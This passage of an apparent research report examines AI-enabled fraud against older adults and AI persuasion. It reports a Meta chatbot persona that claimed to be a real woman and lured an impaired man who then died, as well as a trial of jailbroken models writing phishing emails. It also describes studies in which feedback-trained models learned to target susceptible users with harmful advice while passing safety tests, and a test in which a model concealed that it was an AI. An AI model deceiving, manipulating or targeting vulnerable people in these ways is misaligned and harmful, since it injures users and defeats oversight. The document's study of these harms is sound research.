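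Older adults filed 3,143 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 (14%), but accounted for $352 million of the $893 million in losses from such complaints (39%). They filed 20% of all complaints, so their complaints mentioned AI less often than average. Criminals may have used AI against them less, or they may have been less likely to recognise it. The FBI warns that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, so these figures are a poor guide to how much AI fraud there is.

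The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count. People aged 60 or over reported losing just over $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $2.4 billion in 2024 and about $600 million in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because some victims complain to both.

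### A few very large losses

Most older fraud victims lose far less than the mean. Among people aged 60 or over who lost money in 2024, the median loss was $900, while the mean was about $22,000 (FTC, 2025). For people aged 80 or over, the median was $1,650. According to FTC figures published by the older people's organisation AARP, the median was about $417 for people in their twenties and $497 for all ages.

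In 2025, the 6% of older victims who reported losing at least $100,000 accounted for 70% of the age group's total losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Such reports rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025. Relative to their share of the population, older adults were nearly twice as likely as younger ones to report a loss that large in 2024.

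One obvious reason for older adults' larger losses is that they have more money to lose. Baby boomers, who are now about 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, while millennials hold 11% (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). Wealth probably doesn't explain everything. Older people might also take longer to notice a fraud and keep paying, which would increase their losses even if they were no more likely to fall for the first attempt.

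### How often older adults lose money

The FTC found that older adults reported losing money to fraud at a lower rate than people aged 18 to 59, after adjusting for the size of each group. One would expect the opposite if older adults were much easier to defraud. About 74% of older adults' fraud reports in 2024 involved no loss. The share was the same in 2025, when about 123,000 of their 469,597 reports involved a loss.

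The pattern seems to continue into very old age. Shimpi's *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* charts the agency's 2025 data for Illinois. Among people aged 19 or under who reported a fraud, 41.5% had lost money, with a median loss of $129. Among those aged 80 or over, 16.0% had lost money, but their median loss was $1,500.

These percentages do not measure susceptibility, because most people who ignore a scam never report it. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people each receive one scam call, and 20 in each group lose money and report it. If 20 of the younger people who lost nothing also report the call, half of the younger group's reports involve a loss. If 60 of the older people who lost nothing report it, only a quarter of the older group's reports involve a loss, although the two groups are equally easy to fool. Older people may be more willing to report a scam call, or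 have more time to do it.

The lower rate of reported losses in the older population is better evidence, because it does not depend on how many people report failed attempts. But it still depends on how many attempts people receive, how susceptible they are and what share of victims report their losses. If older adults receive at least as many attempts as younger ones and report their losses at least as often, they must be less susceptible on average. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, older victims might hide a loss for fear that their children will take over their finances.

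### The losses nobody reports

The cost of fraud is very uncertain because most victims never contact the authorities. The FTC cites a survey in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The agency estimates that fraud cost older adults between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024. For 2025, Rijo gives the agency's range as $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, so the $3 billion that people reported could be anywhere from a fortieth to almost a quarter of the true cost.

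The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how often people report very large losses. The frauds in the survey research usually involved small sums. Someone who loses their savings has a stronger reason to contact the authorities, but may also be more ashamed. In 2024, older adults reported about $1.6 billion in losses of more than $100,000 each. The true total would be $1.6 billion if victims reported all such losses, but about $33 billion if they reported only one in twenty.

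Under-reporting also makes it harder to compare age groups. If younger people rarely report losing $50, the median of the losses they do report will be too high, and the true gap between young and old will be larger than it looks. Age is optional on the agency's form, and only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included it.

### Getting the money back

Victims can sometimes recover large sums if they act quickly. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. According to the FTC, the team intervened in 2,651 cases in 2024 and froze $469 million (72%) of the $651.5 million involved. In one case, an older person wired $49,500 after a fake Microsoft warning, and the team froze all of it.

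Those cases are a small and probably favourable selection, covering only about 4% of the $16.6 billion in losses that people of all ages reported to the FBI that year. Banks usually cannot reverse cryptocurrency payments, and complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $4.3 billion of older adults' losses in 2025, more than half of the total.

Older victims also have less time to earn back the money they lose. A 30-year-old who loses $20,000 may have decades of wages ahead, while a retired person may have to live on less permanently. Fraud against older adults can therefore be more serious than fraud against younger ones, even if both groups are equally easy to deceive.

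### Different scams, different ages

Older adults seem to be at higher risk from some kinds of fraud. After adjusting for population, the FTC found that in 2024 they were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam, in which a fraudster pretends to fix a computer problem. They were also nearly three times as likely to report losing money to a fake prize or lottery, 39% more likely to report losing it to a romance scam, and 36% more likely to report losing it to someone impersonating the government.

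Younger people were more likely than older adults to report losing money to other kinds of fraud, such as online shopping fraud, and much more likely to report losing it to job and investment scams. Older adults still lost more in total to investment scams than to any other type of fraud, because those who fell for them lost so much.

Susceptibility may explain part of this pattern. Someone who is unsure how computers work has less reason to doubt a pop-up warning about a virus. But criminals may also aim more tech support scams at older people, and younger people probably come across more fake shops because they buy more online. Complaint data cannot show how much each of these factors contributes.

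Testing whether older adults are easier to defraud requires an experiment that sends the same messages to people of different ages. Few of the phishing trials with AI-written emails allow that comparison. The 2023 trial tested students, and the German university analysed clicks only for whole groups of employees. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports clicks from 12 of 108 older volunteers, but had no younger group for comparison. This 11% is not comparable with the click rate of about 54% for model-written emails in the 2024 trial, because the emails, the recruitment and the information about each recipient all differed.

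A good experiment would also include genuine messages. An older person who ignores every email from an unknown sender will avoid all phishing from strangers but also miss a real message from a new doctor. That person is cautious, but not necessarily better at recognising fraud. Someone else could recognise most scams but click quickly when busy.

### Cognitive decline and loneliness

Averages for everyone over 60 can hide a minority at much higher risk. Suppose that 90% of a group have a 1% chance of falling for a scam, and that the other 10%, who have dementia, have a 4% chance. The average is 1.3%, only slightly higher than for people without dementia, but the people with dementia make up 31% of the victims. A study that finds little difference between the average 70-year-old and the average 40-year-old would not show that older people with dementia are safe.

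Cognitive decline probably increases the risk of being defrauded. Fraudsters often hurry their victims, and people checking a story under pressure have to remember what the caller said earlier and notice when it changes. Dementia also often affects people's ability to manage money early, sometimes before a diagnosis, so they and their families may not know that they need extra protection.

In FTC complaint data, another person, such as an adult child or a carer, filed 15.8% of the reports for victims aged 80 or over, compared with 5.7% for people in their seventies and 2% to 4% for younger groups. The median loss in these third-party reports was $6,000 for victims aged 80 or over and $549 for those in their twenties. Third-party reports showed higher losses than victims' own reports in every age group, and the difference was largest among older people. This may be an indirect sign that people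 who need help to file a report are also worse at noticing a fraud before it becomes expensive, but families may just be more likely to step in when the loss is large.

Loneliness could also raise the risk by making people more welcoming to a friendly stranger. Older adults filed 44% of the complaints about romance and similar confidence scams that the FBI received in 2025, and they suffered 63% of the losses. A chatbot that is always available and attentive might appeal most to people with few others to talk to, but the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues was too small to compare lonely people with others.

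The romance figures are also weak evidence about loneliness. An older person may be widowed and looking for a partner without being especially lonely, and someone who never uses a dating site will meet fewer romance scammers. Fraud can also cause loneliness, because scammers often encourage secrecy and victims may withdraw from their families out of shame. To find out which comes first, researchers would have to measure people's loneliness before any of them are defrauded and then follow them for years. They would have to do the same for cognitive decline, because the distress of losing one's savings could lower a person's score on a memory test.

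### Whether models persuade older people more easily

People who resist fraud might still be open to other kinds of persuasion, such as a chatbot's arguments about pensions. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded changed the size of the AI's lead over humans. Age did not change it significantly after a correction for the number of tests. Only two characteristics did: how much people agreed with the position beforehand and how much they knew about the issue.

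This is some evidence against the idea that AI's advantage over humans is greater with older people, but it is not strong evidence that the advantage is the same at every age. The AI's lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points across the study's subgroups, and splitting participants into smaller groups makes each estimate less precise. Correcting for many tests also makes a modest difference harder to detect.

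More importantly, the AI's lead over human persuaders doesn't measure how easily people are persuaded. Suppose the AI moved younger people by 13 points and older people by 18, while human persuaders moved them by 7 and 12. The AI's lead would be six points in both groups, so an analysis of the lead would find no effect of age, even though older people would be easier for both humans and AI to persuade.

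The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues weakly suggest that age makes little difference. GPT-4o was about as effective at debunking theories in the third experiment as in the second, although participants in the third were about 11 years younger on average. But the model had different instructions in the two experiments, and a modest difference in average age is weak evidence about people in their eighties.

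In those experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so older people, who tend to use chatbots less, might be more susceptible. But if they also trust chatbots less, that could protect them. Their susceptibility might also depend on how much they know about the topic, since an older person may know a lot about pensions but very little about cryptocurrency.

### People missing from online experiments

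The older people in online studies aren't typical of their age group. A 75-year-old who takes paid surveys on Prolific and types to strangers is probably more comfortable with technology than most people that age. Matching participants' ages to the population doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't make the 75-year-olds in the study more typical.

An experiment's rules can exclude even more people. Hackenburg and colleagues left out persuadees who failed a check that they were engaging with the task, and their platform ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes. Such rules improve the data, but they would tend to remove people who type slowly, lose track of a conversation or need help with a website. Participants also had to give informed consent, which some people with dementia cannot do.

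People who don't take part in these studies may be easier to persuade than those who do, especially if they have dementia. But some of them would never have a long text conversation with a stranger or a chatbot, so a persuasive model could not easily reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently.

Text may also be the wrong medium to study for the oldest people. The FTC found that people aged 80 or over reported far higher losses to scams that began with a phone call than to those that began in any other way. Social media was a distant second. Among all older adults, the median loss was $2,210 when the fraud began with a call and $650 when it began on social media. A model's speed would help it less on a call, because people can't follow speech at 294 words per second. Experiments with typed messages could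 therefore overstate how well a model would do against an 85-year-old on the phone, or understate it if a convincing voice matters more than the number of arguments.

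## Models used against older adults and other vulnerable people

Heiding and Lermen's phishing trial with older volunteers comes closest to testing the common fear that criminals will use chatbots to target older people. Other evidence comes from real frauds, people who became attached to chatbots, and simulations in which models learned to single out susceptible users.

### A phishing trial with older volunteers

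Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters, whose full report appeared in Carrier Management (2025). They recruited 108 unpaid volunteers through a large community for older people in Southern California and a computer club in Northern California. The volunteers knew only that they were joining a behavioural study on emails.

Reporters had several chatbots write a few dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Anyone who clicked the link saw a page that explained the study and asked some questions.

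Twelve people clicked, or 11.1%. For small samples, a common way to calculate the confidence interval is Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 12/108 and n = 108, this gives (0.129 ± 0.062) / 1.036, or 6.5% to 18.4%. The true rate for people like these volunteers could therefore be anywhere from about one in 15 to nearly one in five.

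The click rate per email was lower. Heiding and Lermen report sending 268 emails, about 2.5 per person, and 12 of them (4.5%) got a click. The counts for the individual models add up to 269, so one of the published numbers must be slightly wrong.

| Model that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |

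These counts don't reliably show which model deceives best. The trial used only nine emails, so a model's result may depend on whether its email offered something people wanted. ChatGPT got no clicks, but its true click rate could be as high as about 10%, which is above Meta AI's 8.8%.

Reuters compared the 11% with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of simulated phishing emails in 2024. Proofpoint's figure is per email, so the right comparison is with the older volunteers' per-email rate of 4.5%. The interval for that rate is about 2.6% to 7.7%, so the volunteers may have clicked about as often as the employees did. The emails and settings were too different for the comparison to show much about age.

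The trial had no younger group. It also had no emails written by people, so it can't show whether a model does better than a human fraudster. Nobody could lose money, and the linked page did not ask for bank details, so the trial doesn't show how many of the 12 would have been defrauded.

The click rate may underestimate how often people would click in real life, because volunteers who receive several emails within a few days of joining a study on emails may be on their guard. It may also be an overestimate, because the reporters picked the most convincing emails. But a criminal would do the same, and could also test emails on a small group first.

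Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, was one of those who clicked on an email about discounts for older people. He told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount and couldn't explain why he had clicked. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scammer who claimed Gan owed a delivery fee, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

### How AI companies and senators responded

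In a separate test of six models from 2025, Heiding and Lermen found that the models differed widely in how often they refused to write phishing messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 refused most often.

Google retrained its Gemini chatbot after Reuters told it the results, but the company declined to describe the changes. Anthropic said that phishing breaks its rules and that it may suspend or ban people who try it. Meta said it invests in safeguards and keeps testing its models. OpenAI said it works to disrupt scammers but declined to comment on the results for GPT-5. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond.

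OpenAI had known about the problem since at least March 2023, when it wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that the model was useful for drafting phishing emails and that it had trained the model to refuse malicious requests. Former OpenAI staff told Reuters that commercial pressure discourages strict refusals. A model that refuses too much also turns away legitimate users, such as a bank preparing a training exercise, who may then move to a more permissive competitor.

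US senators cited the investigation repeatedly. Senator Mark Kelly cited it in a letter requesting a hearing on AI and older people (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2025). In December 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Maggie Hassan asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity AI what they were doing to prevent scams (The Washington Times, 2025). In February 2026, Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine the use of chatbots to defraud older adults.

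The hearing took place on 29 July 2026. On the same day, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly wrote to the heads of nine AI companies, according to LeadingAge, an association of organisations that serve older people. In the letters (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2026), the senators asked for answers by 31 August. They asked how many users fall into each age group up to 85 and over, whether the companies record financial losses, hospital stays and deaths among users, and whether older users have different patterns of harm. They also asked whether a chatbot can recognise when a user describes being scammed, for example by mentioning gift cards or wire transfers.

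Good answers would help fill a large gap, because only the companies can see how older people use their chatbots. The letters provide little evidence on how susceptible older people are. They say that ageing appears to make people easier to deceive, but cite a news item about brain research from 2012, years before chatbots like these existed.

### Voices, faces and text in real frauds

The best-known frauds against older people that involve AI use fake voices and faces. *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans*, published by the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), describes three of them:

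| Victim | Age | What the fraudster used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Beauchamp | 82 | Fake video of Elon Musk promoting an investment | More than $690,000 |
| Abigail Ruvalcaba | 66 | Fake video messages from a soap opera actor | More than $81,000, plus most of the proceeds from selling her home |
| Sharon Brightwell | 82 | Cloned voice of her daughter, in tears after a supposed car accident | More than $15,000 |

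These cases provide little evidence of how persuasive language models are. A voice that sounds like the victim's daughter mainly makes a false identity believable, and a human may have written every word. Ruvalcaba also exchanged messages with the fraudster for some time, but the committee doesn't say in its account whether a model wrote any of them.

It can be hard to establish that a fraudster used AI. Investigators can examine a video if the victim still has it, and anyone can check whether Musk ever promoted the investment. A phone call often leaves no recording. The committee says Brightwell heard an AI clone but does not explain how anyone ruled out a human impersonator. Text messages are even harder to attribute, because a fluent message could come from a model or a person.

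The FBI's figures don't solve this problem. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the bureau counted complaints that referred to AI. Its total therefore misses victims who never noticed the AI and includes people who wrongly suspected it. By the end of 2025, an FBI programme had contacted more than 8,100 suspected victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 77% of them hadn't known they were being defrauded. Such people would be unlikely to know who or what had written their messages. The bureau's total also mixes text with voices and videos. AARP says the losses include those from calls that used cloned voices to describe a relative in distress and from investment schemes that used fake videos.

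Most of the evidence that fraudsters use language models comes from people who have worked in scam operations. Three people who had worked under duress in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions convincingly. One of them, Duncan Okindo from Kenya, called it "the most-used AI tool" for scammers. Their accounts match what scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues in interviews. AI companies can also see misuse in their own records, and Anthropic told Reuters it had caught and banned scammers who tried to use Claude for phishing.

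This is good evidence that criminals use models to write to victims, some of whom are surely older adults. But it does not link a particular model's messages to a particular older person's loss, or show that the person would have resisted a message written by a human.

Some widely repeated statistics are less reliable than they look. The committee's report states that 82% of phishing emails are now made with AI's help, a figure from KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training. It also repeats the 54% click rate from Heiding and colleagues' 2024 trial, which was too small and too focused on universities to estimate how often older Americans would click.

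### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

The clearest case of a language model persuading an older person to do something harmful involved no fraudster. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, packed a bag to visit a woman in New York who was in fact a Facebook chatbot. He'd had a stroke almost ten years earlier and had recently got lost while walking in his neighbourhood, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*.

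The woman was "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had developed with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting* reports that on Facebook Messenger the chatbot repeatedly insisted it was real, flirted with him and gave him an address. His family begged him to stay at home. He left in the evening, fell in a car park near a railway station, and died three days later of head and neck injuries, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*. Meta declined to discuss his death and said only that the persona was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be.

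AI was certainly involved in this case, because his daughter found the conversations and the persona belonged to Meta. The chatbot deceived him with a false claim and a false identity, and its influence outweighed his family's pleas. Seeming to be a woman who wanted to see him was enough to persuade him, without skilful argument.

His cognitive impairment probably mattered more than his age. Most 76-year-olds would have doubted the story or checked it with someone, and a much younger person with a similar brain injury might not have. The case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often. OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026) notes that Reuters later won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on Meta's chatbots and fraudulent advertisements.

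A model can also harm an older person without impersonating anyone. The letters from the Senate Special Committee on Aging mention Joe Riley, a 75-year-old who repeatedly put off recommended cancer treatment after relying on AI tools for medical advice. The tools' answers may have persuaded him to delay, or he may have been looking for support for a decision he had already made.

### Companion chatbots, minors and isolated people

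Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner, and general assistants such as ChatGPT often do the same. People who trust these chatbots may follow their advice, buy what they recommend or tell them things a fraudster could use.

The evidence on minors consists mainly of individual cases and surveys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship, and lawsuits over the deaths of young users. One of those users was Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*. Determining how much the chatbot contributed to his death would require a close reading of the conversations and of what else was happening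 in his life.

Company policy can also expose minors to harm. Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Bloomberg Law's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) reported that in October 2025 senators asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI how they verify users' ages and report safety incidents. The effect on minors will be difficult to estimate well, because researchers can hardly assign children at random to a chatbot that might harm them.

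Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran a four-week experiment in which 2,028 adults in the UK talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday. The versions differed in how much they used behavior meant to build a relationship, such as joking, simulating emotions, claiming to have had human experiences and showing interest in the user.

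The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents this trait inside the model. While the model was writing, they multiplied the vector by λ and added the result to the model's internal state. Values of λ ranged from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. This let them adjust the model's warmth much more finely than written instructions would have. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy.

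People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Their attachment, however, grew. Each week, the researchers asked how sad people felt when their conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month for everyone, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions. On average, it was 6.0 points higher with those versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones, and people's wish for future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher.

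Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" the chatbot more while "liking" it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. About 23% of all participants showed it. Relationship-seeking versions led to one extra case for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding ones, and to one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. The pattern is an early sign of possible dependence, not a diagnosis, and someone could fit it because of small changes in a few ratings.

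The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than a separate group who had only one conversation, which suggests that they missed a benefit rather than being harmed. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between those two groups.

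Attachment peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5 and was lower with warmer models. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, much as personal data had only a small effect in the political experiments.

The experiment measured attachment, not persuasion. It found that relationship-seeking versions of the model increased reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by 2.7 points. But nobody used the relationship to sell anything or ask for money, as a scammer would after weeks of building trust.

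The study also provides more evidence about adults in general than about isolated people. In a survey before the study, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of having done so by 0.98, so a 70-year-old's odds were about 45% (0.98⁴⁰) of a 30-year-old's. Older people may be less exposed to companion chatbots for now, but the survey doesn't show how a lonely widow would respond to one. Kirk and colleagues warn that more vulnerable users could suffer direct harm.

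### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Meta designed Big sis Billie to flirt, but a model could also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how this might happen when a company trains a model on its users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B in conversations with simulated users, played by another model, using the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users reward encouragement. Giving everyone sensible advice pleases 980 users, and encouraging everyone pleases 20. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please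 all 1,000, so training pushes it to look for signs of who is susceptible.

The model learned to do this even when only 2% of users were susceptible. It encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Susceptible users were easy to identify because their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues got similar results without such information.

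When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it made the model look safer on the tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in a setting where a booking system failed, the model learned to talk the user out of the trip instead of falsely claiming to have booked it.

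All of this was done with simulated users, who may have been much easier to read than real people. A real company might also notice if its chatbot praised drug use. Williams and colleagues argue that their result requires only a small minority of users who reward bad advice, which seems plausible.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether larger models would behave better. They trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three similar settings, where half of the simulated users were susceptible. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its replies to susceptible users were than its replies to others. The last column shows the correlation between this gap and model size, where −1 would mean that every larger model had a smaller gap, and +1 that every larger model had a bigger one.

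| Setting | Model's role | Sign that a user is susceptible | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Therapist or life coach | Stated in the user's description | −0.84 |
| Advice on trying something harmful | General assistant | Wording of the message | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant | Wording of the message | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but worse as general assistants. Further tests suggested that both the role and the kind of cue affected the results. The therapist role may lead a capable model to act on its duty to the user, while a capable assistant may be better at detecting from someone's wording that they want approval.

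The second and third settings seem closer to how most people use chatbots. But the models were small and are now old, so the trend may not hold for frontier models. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that training a model only on its own typical replies gave some protection, because a well-behaved model rarely produces harmful ones.

Neither study defined susceptibility by age. A model trained on feedback could learn to treat older users differently if their ratings differed in a way it could exploit, but it could just as easily single out anxious teenagers or people who are easily flattered.

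### Laws on exploiting age

The European Union's AI Act addresses this kind of targeting directly. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and it bans the sale or use of an AI system when all of the following are true:

- the system exploits a vulnerability that a person or group has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation;
- its aim or effect is to distort their behaviour materially;
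- this causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Age covers both the old and the young. A company could break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. This matters for models that learn to manipulate during training. The other conditions narrow the ban considerably. A chatbot that persuades an older person to buy a slightly overpriced kettle would probably not cause significant harm. An ordinary phishing email that reaches an older person might not exploit that person's age, although it would still be fraud. The Act doesn't mention loneliness, so it would protect an isolated adult only if courts treated isolation as a relevant social situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

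The United States has mostly addressed the problem with laws on fraud and impersonation. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission barred AI-generated voices in robocalls, according to FedScoop. Texas has made it a crime to run financial scams with AI-generated media or phishing messages, but the law doesn't hold AI providers liable. Heiding and Lermen want AI companies to be liable for losses that result from inadequate safeguards. Liability would give the companies a reason to refuse more requests from scammers, though they might also refuse more legitimate requests.

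Several federal bills would go further. The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, introduced in December 2025, and the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, introduced in March 2026, both went to the Senate's commerce committee. Representative Vern Buchanan leads the House version of the second bill. A supporter quoted by his office says it targets scams that use fake voices and videos to steal from older people. Legis1 reports that the Trump administration has also asked Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI scams aimed at older Americans.

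The Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced on 23 July 2026, is more relevant to the Wongbandue case. *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, from Kelly's office, says the bill would require companies to tell users when they are talking to AI and forbid them from presenting a chatbot as human. Chatbots would have to give extra warnings in conversations about subjects such as health care and estate planning. Companies would also have to take steps against designs that encourage excessive reliance, discourage people from asking their families for help, or press them to keep talking when they try to stop.

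The ban on posing as a human would have applied to what Big sis Billie told Wongbandue. A notice alone might not have been enough for someone with his impairment, who could have forgotten or misunderstood it. The rule would also do little against a scammer who runs a model privately and is already breaking fraud laws. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

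## Whether laboratory results carry over to the world

A model that persuades people better than professionals do in an experiment might still do little harm outside one. The argument for large-scale harm needs four more premises: people will enter conversations with a persuasive model, its effect will last long enough to matter, changed opinions will lead to changed actions, and attempts will become cheap enough to make in huge numbers. Each premise is open to objections, but most of these objections are weaker for fraud than for elections.

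### Getting people to talk

Almost everyone in the experiments had agreed to a conversation and was paid for it. Rand, who co-wrote the 2024 study on conspiracy beliefs, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and that getting them to engage is hard.

Some campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate, text thousands of voters at once and record what each one wants. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns used such bots mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied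 and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters would get replies from 17,000, of whom 1,700 to 3,400 would stay engaged that long.

虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, summarises a news feature in *Science* and reports that only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to chat with an AI about politics. That share would depend heavily on who was invited and how the invitation was worded.

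*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people judged AI campaign outreach negatively, which could make them less willing to take part. The researchers described a campaign's outreach to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK, saying that it came from either a human or a chatbot and was meant either to inform or to persuade. But participants were reacting to a description, and someone who disapproves of AI outreach might still answer a friendly text.

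A campaign could also hide that its persuader is an AI. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time. When the researchers added one instruction never to do so, the rate fell below 5%.

Attention would be less of a problem if the persuasion came from a chatbot people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. In a UK survey of 2,499 people, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. It is less clear how many people ask chatbots about money.

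*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which participants used a chatbot that tried to bring up universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, when the conversation allowed. After five weeks, only a third of the treatment group had discussed it with the chatbot. The researchers then changed the platform, for example by suggesting economic topics on the homepage, and exposure reached 60% by the end of the eighth week. They estimate that reaching that level without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks. Most people do not ask a chatbot about anything close to basic income, and a chatbot that raised it during an unrelated task, such as helping with a recipe, would seem odd.

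Low exposure probably doesn't explain the whole result. If each exposed person had moved by ten points and kept the new opinion, the treatment group would have moved by six points on average, which is not a small effect. The conversations may have been less persuasive than those in laboratory studies, or their effects may have faded before the final survey.

The number of people a message reaches can also matter more than how persuasive it is. In the expert study, the AI's conversations moved people 1.5 to 3 times as far as the humans' did, depending on the group, but audience sizes can differ by a factor of thousands. An advertisement shown to ten million people may therefore change more minds than a much more persuasive chatbot that talks to ten thousand.

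A low reply rate is a much smaller problem for a fraudster than for a political campaign, because a campaign needs particular voters in particular places, while a fraudster can take money from anyone who answers. Romance-baiting gangs already work this way. The people who answer a stranger's message may also be more trusting or lonelier than average.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the people from their expert studies to a follow-up survey. About seven in ten of those who had discussed policies (2,782 people) rated the same positions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations (median 10 months). The table shows effects compared with the control group, in percentage points, for conversations with a follow-up rating.

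| | Straight after | At follow-up | 95% CI at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

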